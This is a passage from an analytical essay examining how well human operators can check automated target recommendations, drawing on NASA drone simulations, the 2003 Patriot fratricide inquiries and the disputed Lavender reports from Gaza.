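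One consultant took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. But Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said the limit depended on what the operator had to do. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) had said in an earlier NASA presentation, *Multi-UAS HITL*, that it depended largely on task load and how much the automation helped. The consultant's limit of four is therefore hard to defend as a general rule, especially since it rests partly on opinions about static displays.

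In a later NASA simulation, one ground supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft on routes around San Francisco Bay. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* says that the researchers measured workload, awareness and communication delays. These measures could show whether a supervisor keeps up with air traffic control, but not whether the supervisor would notice a wrong target label. Wisk, which took part in the simulation, is developing such aircraft and has a commercial interest in the result.

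### How many drones military operators supervise

Military operators generally work with far fewer vehicles than the OFFSET commanders did. Each MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has a basic crew of two, according to the US Air Force's fact sheet. A pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons.

Some Ukrainian units have used software that lets small drones coordinate an attack. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that, with the software, a typical three-drone mission needed three people instead of nine. That is still one person per drone. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike.

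This arrangement moves the person's decision earlier. An operator who approves a target before the attack may have time to check it, but may not get another chance if the situation changes. The account came largely from the company that made the software and a unit that used it, and it did not measure how often anyone caught a wrong target.

Developers are aiming for much larger numbers of aircraft. *GURU* describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft and is designed so that a person approves consequential actions. The number of aircraft the software can coordinate doesn't show how many approvals one person can check. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour and a proper check took 12 seconds, 200 aircraft would create 40 minutes of checking an hour. Two approvals per aircraft would take 80 minutes, more than one operator could complete in the hour.

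### Trust and time pressure in the Patriot incidents

Some of the best-documented evidence on target decisions in combat comes from the official inquiries into Patriot, an air-defence system whose software classifies objects detected by radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft.

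*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) found that an air-defence battery's software had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Several other failures contributed. The software's criteria for identifying this kind of missile were too broad, and the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic. More scepticism might have made the crew hesitate, but they had few ways to check the software's classification.

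The US Defense Science Board (2005), in *Patriot System Performance*, also criticised the emphasis on trust, finding that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when operators might not have time to assess each threat, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

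These findings are much stronger evidence about trust than about task load. The operators in the Tornado incident were under severe time pressure, but the inquiries do not establish that operators depended on the software because they had too many tasks. They seem to have followed procedures designed for a much heavier attack. Procedures that prepare for overload can therefore lead operators to depend on software even when they are not overloaded.

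The software's alerts were also less trustworthy because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so a substantial share of the alerts could be false, as in the earlier example with rare targets.

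An inquiry into a disaster has no comparison group, so it can't show how often other crews rejected a wrong classification, or how many mistakes crews would have made without the software. Investigators also know that the aircraft was friendly, which can make the warning signs seem clearer than they were at the time. Each Patriot crew was operating an air-defence battery, so the incidents provide no direct evidence about the effect of supervising more vehicles.

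### The reports about Lavender and the army's denial

A more recent case concerns the number of recommendations a system makes. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

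One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the article, the main check was whether the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Checking the person's sex could catch only a few of those errors, because most men are not militants.

The Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what the software did and how much checking took place.

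Even if the officers' account is accurate, it does not show that workload caused them to stop checking. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. The officers may have had many other duties, and they described pressure to produce more targets. But they also said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, the brief checks were a matter of policy, and an officer with fewer names to review might have checked them just as briefly.

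The 20-second figure is also hard to compare with times from drone experiments. With a clear image, a reviewer might be able to tell a truck from a tank in that time. Deciding whether a person belongs to an armed group requires different evidence and may be impossible in 20 seconds, even for an attentive reviewer.

No independent public record shows how often officers accepted wrong recommendations, or how they performed with fewer cases or without the system. The officers may have wanted to expose what they had done or distance themselves from it, and the army had an interest in defending its conduct. Because the officers were reviewing names rather than supervising vehicles, the dispute is not evidence of how adding another drone would affect an operator's dependence on a target aid.
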